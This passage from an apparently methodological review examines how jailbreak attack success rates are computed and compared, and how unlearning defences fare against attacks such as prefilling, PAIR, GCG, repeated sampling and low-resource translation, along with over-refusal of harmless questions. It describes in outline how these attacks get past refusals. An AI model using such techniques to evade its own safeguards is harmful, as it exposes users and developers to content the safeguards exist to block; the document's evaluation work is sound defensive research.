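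The best remedy is to validate the judge on both models' replies to the attacks used in the test. People should label a random sample of the replies the judge flagged and another of those it didn't, without knowing which model wrote them. Labelling only the flagged replies shows how many reported successes are false, but not how many real successes the judge missed. If one model's replies contain much more nonsense than the other's, the labellers may guess which model wrote them, so the label definitions need to be clear enough that guessing has little effect on the labels.

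## Turning verdicts into a rate

Researchers combine a judge's verdicts into a single figure in several ways, and they call nearly all of the results an attack success rate. In the original GPTFuzzer experiments, the same 7,700 replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat to human-written templates gave rates from 1.2% to 54%, depending on what one counted.

### One table, several rates

Suppose a test has five harmful questions and two attacks. The first attack has four role-play templates, R1 to R4, and the second has one persuasion template, P1. The model replies once to each of the 25 prompts, and the judge scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

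| Question | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let Jᵢⱼ be the verdict for question i with template j, n the number of questions and K the number of attempts per question. Both n and K are 5 here.

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per reply | Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ ÷ (n × K) | 6 ÷ 25 = 24% |
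| Averaged over attacks | Σₐ ASRₐ ÷ number of attacks | (15% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 37.5% |
| Best template | maxⱼ (Σᵢ Jᵢⱼ ÷ n) | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Any success among K attempts | Σᵢ maxⱼ Jᵢⱼ ÷ n | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

The average over attacks is the mean of each attack's per-reply rate, which is 3 ÷ 20 for role-play and 3 ÷ 5 for persuasion. It exceeds the overall per-reply rate because the single persuasion template counts as much as all four role-play templates. If each attack's rate is instead the share of questions on which any of its templates worked, the rate is 60% for both attacks and for their average.

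The per-reply rate is at most the best template's rate, which is at most the rate for any success. The success rate of an attacker with time for only two or three attempts falls between the per-reply rate and the 80%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give a formula for such cases that needs no further testing. If c of a question's K replies succeeded, the probability that a random selection of k replies includes at least one success is

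1 − C(K − c, k) ÷ C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Question 1 has two successes in five, so two random attempts would include a success with probability 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Averaged over all five questions, the rate is 24% for one attempt, 44% for two, 60% for three, 72% for four and 80% for five.

Papers can use the same label, such as "Top-1", for different rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Yu and colleagues use it for the success rate of the best single template, while Chu and colleagues use it for the share of questions on which at least one attempt succeeds. In the table above, the first rate is 60% and the second is 80%. Both rates tend to rise as researchers add templates, even if the new templates are no better than the old ones.

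### Repeated attempts

The formula used earlier for GPTFuzzer's query budget applies to any series of independent attempts on a question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success. The probability that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 60%.

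Randomly sampled replies to the same prompt are independent, unlike the attempts in an adaptive attack. Repeating a prompt is useless under greedy decoding, because the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same reply every time.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using it with p averaged across questions can badly overstate the risk. Suppose the average p across 100 questions is 1%. If every question has a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts at each should yield answers to about 60 of them. If ten questions have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, but the attacker can get answers to at most ten questions.

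The *Leak@k* results show how much this matters. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. They generated 200 replies to each question, with enough randomness for the wording to vary, and used an automatic check to determine whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table gives the estimated share of questions with at least one correct answer.

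| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the facts | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The retrained model's replies were correct 16.9% of the time on average. If that chance had been the same for every question, 128 replies to each would have included a correct answer for practically all of them. Only 62.2% of the questions got a correct answer, so some must have been far easier than others.

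The retrained model never saw the facts, so its correct answers were presumably guesses. With 128 tries, a model can guess an author's field of study without having learned it. BLUR-NPO's rate of 55.2% is therefore less alarming than it looks on its own, because the retrained model's rate is higher. The ranking also depends on the number of replies, since LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single reply but more often in 128.

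RULE-GradDiff is the researchers' own method. It repeatedly samples replies during training and expands the forget set with those that leak. Its low rates are impressive, but it chooses those replies with an automatic score like the one used in the evaluation, so the results may make it look better than it is.

Random sampling can expose suppressed answers because the first sensitive token is often the main obstacle. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, greedy decoding never selects that token, but random sampling sometimes does, and the model then becomes much more confident about the rest of the answer. A test with one greedy reply per question would miss the suppressed answer.

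Repeating a plain request can even work almost as well as a purpose-built jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study 50 times each, at a high temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply succeeded. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per question, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it is a good reason to compare any jailbreak with the same number of plain requests, as both Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

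### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much such choices can change a benchmark's conclusions. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The judges were a phrase search, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3-30B model following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table averages the results over the three attacked models.

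| Attack | Replies considered per question | Phrase search | Classifier | Qwen with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, a nested science-fiction story | 1 | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
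| Persuasive rewording | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers placed before the request | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training, was the most successful attack according to the phrase search and the classifier, but the least successful according to Qwen. The languages were Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they give the attacker no new information.

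The classifier wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient than Qwen. It found no successes for DeepInception, where Qwen found 56 in 150 cases. Without independent human labels, the disagreement doesn't show which judge was wrong. The judges also handled attacks with several replies differently. The phrase search counted a success if any reply passed, Qwen used the highest-scoring reply, and the classifier judged only the reply that a separate scoring model had selected.

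The average over the eight attacks is 68.3% for the phrase search, 20.0% for the classifier and 26.8% for Qwen. Including the unmodified requests lowers these figures to 62.1%, 17.9% and 24.7%, so a report should state whether its average includes these requests.

Changing the number of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, with Qwen as the judge. DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per question, while rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception rose to 66% when given five replies, and rewriting fell to 16% when cut to a single search. That cut removed four of rewriting's five starting points as well as most of its attempts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of replies.

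In the last experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times with no jailbreak. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. In the main test, with one reply to each request, none of the three judges had found a success on this model. With 100 replies, the rate was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. A manual review found a rate of about 42%, which suggests that many of Qwen's successes were real, but the review had no formal criteria, so it doesn't validate the judge.

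Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They don't claim to have shown that any particular knowledge remains in the model's weights.

The researchers also acknowledge other limits. The models are small, there were only 50 requests, and they did not repeat the complete experiment to measure how much the results vary, so they make no claims of statistical significance. The Qwen model that served as a judge also helped to write the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so those two attacks may have had an advantage when Qwen judged them. The attacks were also adapted to the available computing resources and had unequal budgets, so the table is poor evidence of which one is strongest, though it is much better evidence that the ranking depends on the evaluation method.

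### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is sound if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2-13B-Chat, in which GCG had a success rate of 31% and Generation Exploitation had 89%. Generation Exploitation leaves the question unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. It tried 49 settings and sampled eight replies from each, so it had 392 chances per question. GCG improved its prompt over 500 steps, but only one reply per question was judged. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.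 A fairer test would have judged replies to 392 of the prompts that GCG produced along the way.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% under most settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many questions, but it also created a small chance of success on questions that had previously had almost none, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into successes.

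Two rates can count the same thing and still lack validity. The 160 questions in Chu and colleagues' study were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten questions on political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such questions, including the 83% from plain repetition, is weak evidence of danger.

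As the previous section described, a judge's errors can differ between models. This can happen even when its overall accuracy is the same for both. In one of the paper's examples, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives on the first model and misses more successes on the second.

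Using the same procedure for both models therefore doesn't guarantee comparable results, and it isn't always necessary. Measuring toxic speech across Canada, for example, requires different tests in English and French, but a common definition of toxicity can make their results comparable.

The argument treats the tested questions as a sample from a wider distribution of harmful requests, but for most benchmarks nobody has defined that distribution. A before-and-after test of unlearning can avoid part of this problem by limiting its claim to the listed questions. If both tests use the same questions, attack procedure, number of attempts and decoding settings, the two rates measure the same thing, although the judge's errors may still differ between the two models.

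### Reporting more than one configuration

Even a single named attack has many possible configurations. PAIR, for instance, requires a choice of instructions for the attacking model and a number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers often report only the best configuration. They want researchers to list every configuration they tested, with the success rate of each, and to add two summary measures:

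variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

union coverage = questions on which any configuration succeeded ÷ all questions

Variant sensitivity is zero if all configurations work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the success rate when any one configuration working counts as a success. If each template in the table above counts as a configuration, the best rate is 60% and the mean is 24%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.6. Union coverage is 80%.

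Maple and colleagues tested both measures on 100 questions from HarmBench. They ran PAIR in nine configurations, combining three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds. They also ran 36 configurations of bijection learning, which teaches the model a code through examples and then asks the harmful question in that code.

| Attack and model | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
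|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The Llama result is the most relevant to defences. A developer who saw only the best single version's success rate would conclude that bijection learning works on about one question in six, but for 43 of the 100 questions, at least one version worked.

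Maple and colleagues argue that the highest success rate isn't enough, even if attackers will use the best configuration, because that configuration can still fail on questions that weaker ones break. In the small table, template P1 succeeds on three questions. Adding R1 gains nothing because P1 also succeeds on both of the questions that R1 breaks, but R2's only success is on a question that P1 missed. Published rates alone don't show this overlap, so the proposal also includes union coverage. This takes little extra work because it covers only configurations that the researchers have already run.

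Variant sensitivity has a weakness, however, because it depends on which configurations the researchers include. Bijection learning's best result on Mistral came from a setting that, by the paper's definition, left all 26 letters unchanged, so the question wasn't in code. The six configurations with that setting have a mean of 65.7% and a variant sensitivity of 0.19. The full set has a value of 0.80 largely because it includes 30 configurations with at least some encoding, most of which rarely or never worked. Adding more useless configurations would raise the value further without changing what an attacker could do.

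Union coverage, like other rates that count any success, can rise simply because each additional configuration adds another attempt. Repeating the best configuration might also have broken more questions. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with a single stream of attempts per configuration, so their results don't show how much of the increase from 69% to 88% came from the variety of instructions. Comparing the union with an equal number of runs of the best configuration would separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra attempts.

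### How uncertain a low rate is

All of these rates also depend on which questions the researchers chose and, if the replies are random, on chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises Chouldechova and colleagues for not identifying which weaknesses in the evidence more data would fix. Sampling error is one weakness that more data would fix.

A test with no successes still leaves room for a real risk. After Safe Unlearning, the Llama model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments gave no harmful answers to 100 plain held-out questions. If the true rate is p and the questions are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is the value of p that solves

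(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that would answer one harmful question in 28. A one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end, is about 3.0%. Getting the two-sided limit below 1% would take 368 independent questions with no successes.

Intervals are wider for rates near 50%. Nguyen and colleagues' result of 50% on 50 questions has a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%, without accounting for any errors by the judge.

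Differences between models are uncertain too. In Zhang and colleagues' data, refusal training lowered the Llama model's rate on the same plain questions from 25% to 17%. If the two results came from separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% margin on the 8-point difference would be about ±11 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which uses only the questions whose verdict changed, can do better. If eight questions went from success to failure and none went the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 20 changed in one direction and 12 in the other, the net improvement would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The published percentages fit both cases, so researchers need to publish the verdict for each question.

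### Replies to the same question are related

Suppose researchers put each of 350 questions into 16 jailbreak templates, making 5,600 prompts. Some questions are easier to break than others, so if one template works on a question, another is more likely to work on it too. The 5,600 verdicts therefore contain less information than verdicts on 5,600 unrelated questions would.

The loss depends on the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same question. If each verdict has variance v, the sum of m independent verdicts has variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different verdicts, which makes the total mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The term in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of replies by it gives the effective sample size:

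effective sample size = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With N = 5,600, m = 16 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 1,018. The table shows how the assumed correlation affects the 95% margin around an observed rate of 5%.

| Correlation between verdicts on the same question | Effective sample size | Margin around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,600 | ±0.6 points |
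| 0.1 | 2,240 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.3 | 1,018 | ±1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 659 | ±1.7 points |
| 1 | 350 | ±2.3 points |

If the test finds no successes, the verdicts can't show how strong the correlation is. Treating the replies as independent would put the upper limit at about 0.07%. Counting each question once is more cautious and gives about 1.0%.

Templates cause a similar problem if the results are meant to apply to jailbreaks in general and not only to the 16 in the test. Each template appears in 350 prompts, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same template adds 349 × 0.1, or 34.9, to the design effect. Combined with the correlation of 0.3 for questions, this raises the design effect to 40.4 and reduces the effective sample size to about 139. Adding questions would then help very little, and the researchers would do better to find more varied templates.

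How successes cluster can also matter more than the margin. After Safe Unlearning, the ten hand-written templates succeeded in 8 of 1,000 replies (0.8%) from the Llama model. Those eight successes could all come from one question, with nearly every template succeeding on it, or from eight questions with one success each. The share of questions with any success would be 1% in the first case and 8% in the second.

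When verdicts for each question are available, researchers can use a cluster bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty without assuming how strongly replies to the same question are correlated. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the replies to each question drawn, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of these rates reflects any correlation among replies to the same question. If no reply succeeded, every recalculated rate is zero, so researchers have to use an upper limit based on the number of questions instead.

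## Attack success rates reported for unlearned models

Most published tests of unlearning as a jailbreak defence report large reductions in attack success rate, often to below 10%. However, the figures depend heavily on the attack, and different teams have reported very different results for the same defence.

### Safe Unlearning on held-out questions

The most informative results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested on questions that weren't used in the unlearning. They randomly split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. They then attacked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in six ways. They asked the questions plainly, put them in ten hand-written templates, ran three adaptive attacks (AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR), and used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful reply and the model continues from there.

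The table gives the success rates on the held-out questions.

| Model and training | Plain | Templates | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmless dialogues only | 25% | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| Llama, refusal training | 17% | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama, RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Llama, Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
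| Llama, Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% |
| Mistral, harmless dialogues only | 67% | 74.2% | 94% | 87% | 73% | 92% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 34% | 27.3% | 77% | 84% | 65% | 85% |
| Mistral, RMU | 2% | 14.6% | 18% | 23% | 52% | 3% |
| Mistral, Circuit Breaker | 0% | 7.4% | 8% | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1% | 1.7% | 4% | 5% | 26% | 0% |

The prefilling results are good evidence that unlearning, unlike refusal training, can keep a model from continuing a harmful reply that has already started. A refusal usually comes in the first few words of a reply, and a prefilling attack skips it by writing those words for the model. Refusal training therefore gave little or no protection against prefilling, while Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate to zero on both models.

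PAIR was much harder to stop than the hand-written templates. Safe Unlearning lowered PAIR's success rate on Llama from 80% to 15%, and the templates' rate from 67.8% to 0.8%. Part of the difference comes from how successes are counted. The templates' 0.8% is a share of 1,000 replies, while PAIR's 15% is a share of 100 questions, each attempted repeatedly. Counted per question, the template rate could be as high as 8%, so the gap may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

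On Llama, PAIR succeeded on 14% of the questions used in the unlearning, almost the same rate as on the held-out ones, so a failure to generalise to new questions is not the main reason it succeeded. The forget set contained only one harmful reply to each question, so PAIR may have led the model to a different one. On Mistral, the rate was 17% for the training questions and 26% for the held-out ones, so new questions may have been a weakness for that model.

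The starting rates may also be too high. To isolate the effect of the harmful examples, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended models on the same 1,000 harmless dialogues that the other models received, which they acknowledge may have weakened the models' existing safety training. The fall from 67.8% may therefore be larger than it would have been from Meta's released version of Llama. The comparison with refusal training doesn't have this problem, because both models saw the same dialogues.

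No method did best in every test. Circuit Breaker resisted PAIR better than Safe Unlearning on both models, although a difference of seven or eight questions in 100 could be due to chance. RMU did well on Llama, but PAIR still succeeded on about half the questions on Mistral. Results can differ even more when attacks use a model's internals. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, a white-box attack raised one unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 27% to 62%, while two black-box attacks had no effect.

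### GPTFuzzer results and larger models

Zhang and colleagues report that Safe Unlearning reduced GPTFuzzer's success rate from 39% to 1% on Llama and from 84% to 1% on Mistral. It reduced the success rate of another attack, DRA, from 75% to 7% on Llama and from 76% to 14% on Mistral. Refusal training lowered GPTFuzzer's rate to 22% on Mistral, but on Llama the rate was 48%, higher than the 39% with no defence.

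The paper gives no query budget for GPTFuzzer and doesn't state whether the researchers ran a new search against each unlearned model, so the 1% success rate could come from an adaptive attack that failed or from old templates that no longer worked. In either case, a developer who tested only with GPTFuzzer would have missed most of the questions on which PAIR succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also applied Safe Unlearning to three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the rates on held-out questions before and after the unlearning.

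| Model | Templates | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.5% → 0.6% | 65% → 4% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.5% → 0.2% | 59% → 5% | 86% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.7% → 0.2% | 53% → 1% | 90% → 0% |

The method worked about as well at 32 billion parameters as at 3 billion, so the main results are less likely to depend on model size. But the researchers give no PAIR results for the Qwen models, although PAIR had been the most successful attack on Llama and Mistral after unlearning. They also give no over-refusal rates, so the larger models may have become more reluctant to answer harmless questions. The results don't show how unlearning would perform in a commercial chatbot, which may combine safety training with separate filters.

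### What perplexity measures

A low attack success rate shows that the model rarely gave harmful replies in the test. To look for a change in the model itself, Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of harmful replies written in advance. For a reply of T tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to each token. Before unlearning, held-out harmful replies had a perplexity of 1.71 on Llama, which corresponds to an average probability of about 58% per token. After Safe Unlearning, the perplexity was about 589,000 and the average probability was less than two in a million.

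These values describe one wording of an answer. Suppose an instruction has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity is 2. If training lowers the probability of one token to one in a million and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises to about 53. The model may still be able to give the same instruction using a synonym for that token.

Very high perplexities are a sign of something other than lost knowledge. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000 on any text. A model that knew English but nothing about bombs would have a far lower perplexity, because it could still predict the grammar and the ordinary words. A perplexity of 589,000 is worse than uniform guessing, so training must have pushed the model away from these replies, which could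 happen whether or not the model still has the information in them. Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity of about 260 trillion is even harder to explain by lost knowledge.

The choice of test replies may also have raised the perplexity. Zhang and colleagues used the same uncensored version of Llama 3 to write the harmful replies for both the forget set and the perplexity test, so the unlearned models may have learned to avoid that model's style as well as its content. Replies written by a different model, or by people, would be a better test.

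Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model resists jailbreaks much better if unlearning has made harmful replies sufficiently improbable. Results at the extremes support this: the milder DPO version of Llama, which still predicted harmful replies easily, gave harmful answers to 24.1% of the template prompts, compared with 0.2% for the stronger version. Between the extremes, the relationship is weak. On Mistral, the perplexity of harmful replies was more than 100 times as high after RMU as after the milder version of DPO (about 4,600 compared with 40), yet the template prompts succeeded about twice as often against the RMU model (14.6% compared with 7.7%). Perplexity can therefore help identify a method that has barely changed the model's replies, but it is a poor way to rank methods that have changed them a lot.

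### Over-refusal and general ability

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers must also check how it treats harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues did this with 250 questions from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, and MMLU.

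| Training | Over-refusal, Llama | MT-Bench, Llama | Over-refusal, Mistral | MT-Bench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 4.0% | 6.74 | 2.8% | 5.53 |
| Refusal training | 4.4% | 6.76 | 5.6% | 5.53 |
| DPO with a small β | 35.6% | 6.95 | 24.4% | 5.74 |
| RMU | 11.6% | 6.63 | 2.0% | 6.16 |
| Circuit Breaker | 5.2% | 6.79 | 10.0% | 6.18 |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6% | 6.78 | 7.2% | 5.55 |

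Llama's over-refusal rate rose sharply after Safe Unlearning, but its MT-Bench score didn't fall, and its MMLU score fell only from 67.8 to 67.4. DPO with a small β had both the highest MT-Bench score on Llama and the highest over-refusal rate. General benchmarks and over-refusal tests measure different things, since most MT-Bench questions don't resemble harmful requests. A developer who relied on general benchmarks would conclude that unlearning had done no harm, even though the model would often refuse innocent questions about poisons or weapons.

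Circuit Breaker has the better combination of low success rates and little over-refusal on Llama. However, it is known to produce nonsense, and counting refusals would miss nonsensical replies to harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues note that adding harmless questions with alarming wording to the training data can greatly reduce over-refusal. This would probably help Safe Unlearning too, but they didn't test it. It would also make XSTest less informative if the added questions were similar to the benchmark's.

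The Mistral scores show another problem with the baseline. Circuit Breaker and RMU scored more than half a point higher on MT-Bench than the model trained only on harmless dialogues. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because these methods change only some of the weights, while the others retrain the whole model. If so, retraining on the dialogues had already made Mistral worse at conversation. Safe Unlearning's unchanged score would then mean only that it did no further damage, and the model could still be worse than the one Mistral released.

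### SafeLLM's small margins

Li, Wu and colleagues tested SafeLLM on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J-6B. SafeLLM edits selected layers to suppress harmful tokens. They trained on AdvBench and tested on two other question sets, labelled StrongREJECT and GPTFuzzer. The table gives the success rates of jailbreak prompts on these sets.

| Model and question set | Original | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | CKU | SafeLLM |
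|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, StrongREJECT | 79.7% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna, GPTFuzzer | 72.0% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2, StrongREJECT | 84.1% | 8.1% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2, GPTFuzzer | 78.3% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-J, StrongREJECT | 90.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-J, GPTFuzzer | 76.2% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 5.7% |

In the results Li, Wu and colleagues report, CKU had a lower attack success rate than SafeLLM on Vicuna with the GPTFuzzer questions, and Safe Unlearning had a lower rate than SafeLLM on Llama-2 with the StrongREJECT questions. They nevertheless claim that SafeLLM has the lowest rate for every combination of model and attack. The paper also gives a second rate for each combination, making 12 comparisons. SafeLLM has the lowest rate in seven, ties for the lowest in two and has a higher rate than another method in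 three.

The differences are too small to support a ranking anyway. SafeLLM is always within 1.2 points of its best rival. In the earlier example of 350 questions with 16 prompts each, a moderate correlation gave a margin of about ±1.3 points around a rate of 5%. The paper's results also vary by more than this without explanation. SafeLLM's preferred setting on Vicuna has an attack success rate of 2.2% in one table, but the same model, with identical scores on both general tests, has a rate of 4.2% in another.

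It isn't clear what the test set contains. Li, Wu and colleagues describe 15 jailbreak prompts, 100 harmful themes from AdvBench and 350 questions generated with GPTFuzzer and StrongREJECT. They say they combined each theme with "these three prompts" to make 8,800 queries, but that would make only 300. A second set of 5,600 queries does match 350 questions in 16 versions, perhaps the plain question and 15 jailbreaks. "GPTFuzzer" may refer here only to that project's list of questions, so the 6.5% rate on Vicuna is weak evidence of resistance to GPTFuzzer's search.

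The second rate in each comparison is just as puzzling, because the paper describes it as a retest after unlearning but also reports it for the original models, which had not undergone unlearning.

Li, Wu and colleagues also do not name the judge behind these rates. They mention an external classifier, but only as part of the scoring that guides the unlearning. At measured rates of 5% to 9%, a judge's false positives could account for most of the successes. All four defences fell within this narrow range on all three models, as one would expect if the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the replies to jailbreak prompts. The same pattern could appear if every model answered the same few questions. Every defence scored 0% on plain questions, which suggests that the judge handled ordinary refusals correctly, but replies to jailbreak prompts are often harder to classify.

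Some of the starting rates are also surprising. The original Llama-2 model reportedly answered 37% of the plain AdvBench questions used for training, but when Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2, none of their three judges found any successes. GPT-J's results are even more surprising, because its developers released it in 2021 without training it to follow instructions or refuse requests. In Li, Wu and colleagues' tests, it answered only about 10% of the plain test questions and scored 92% on AlpacaEval, far above Vicuna's 66.6%. They may have used a version with further training, but they don't mention one.

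SafeLLM's effect on general ability depends on the test. On Llama-2, it did not change the scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. But the model's win rate for written answers fell from 93.6% to 89.1% on AlpacaEval and from 87.5% to 82.7% on a similar test. Multiple-choice tests require no writing, so they can easily miss this kind of damage.

### JPU's 70,000 prompts

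*JPU* trains the model to refuse jailbreaks that currently work on it. It introduces MIX-JAIL, a collection of about 70,000 prompts and the largest test set in this group. The table gives the attack success rate on MIX-JAIL and the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest.

| Defence | MIX-JAIL, Llama-2 | MIX-JAIL, Llama-3 | XSTest refusals, Llama-2 | XSTest refusals, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15% | 16.43% | 28.80% | 3.20% |
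| Eraser | 14.76% | 15.90% | 33.33% | 5.22% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% | 27.78% | 5.44% |
| Circuit Breaker | 11.15% | 14.80% | 29.78% | 5.56% |
| CKU | 8.15% | 14.10% | 25.56% | 5.11% |
| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% | 22.40% | 1.60% |

JPU had the lowest rate on both models, but on Llama-3 about three-quarters of the attacks that worked on the original model still worked, assuming that no new ones did. JPU also had the lowest or joint lowest rates on nearly all the other attacks in the paper. The exception was AutoDAN on one set of questions with Llama-3, where JPU's rate was 11.15%, CKU's was 9.83% and Safe Unlearning's was 10.79%.

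All 70,000 prompts in MIX-JAIL come from only 50 harmful questions. Each question was combined with nearly 1,500 templates and other jailbreak texts from six sources, and the results were then filtered.

| Source | Texts applied to each question | Also used in JPU's training |
|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 488 | Yes |
| GPTFuzzer | 481 | Yes |
| ReNeLLM | 475 | Yes |
| Jailbroken | 24 | No |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 9 | Yes |
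| CodeChameleon | 4 | Yes |

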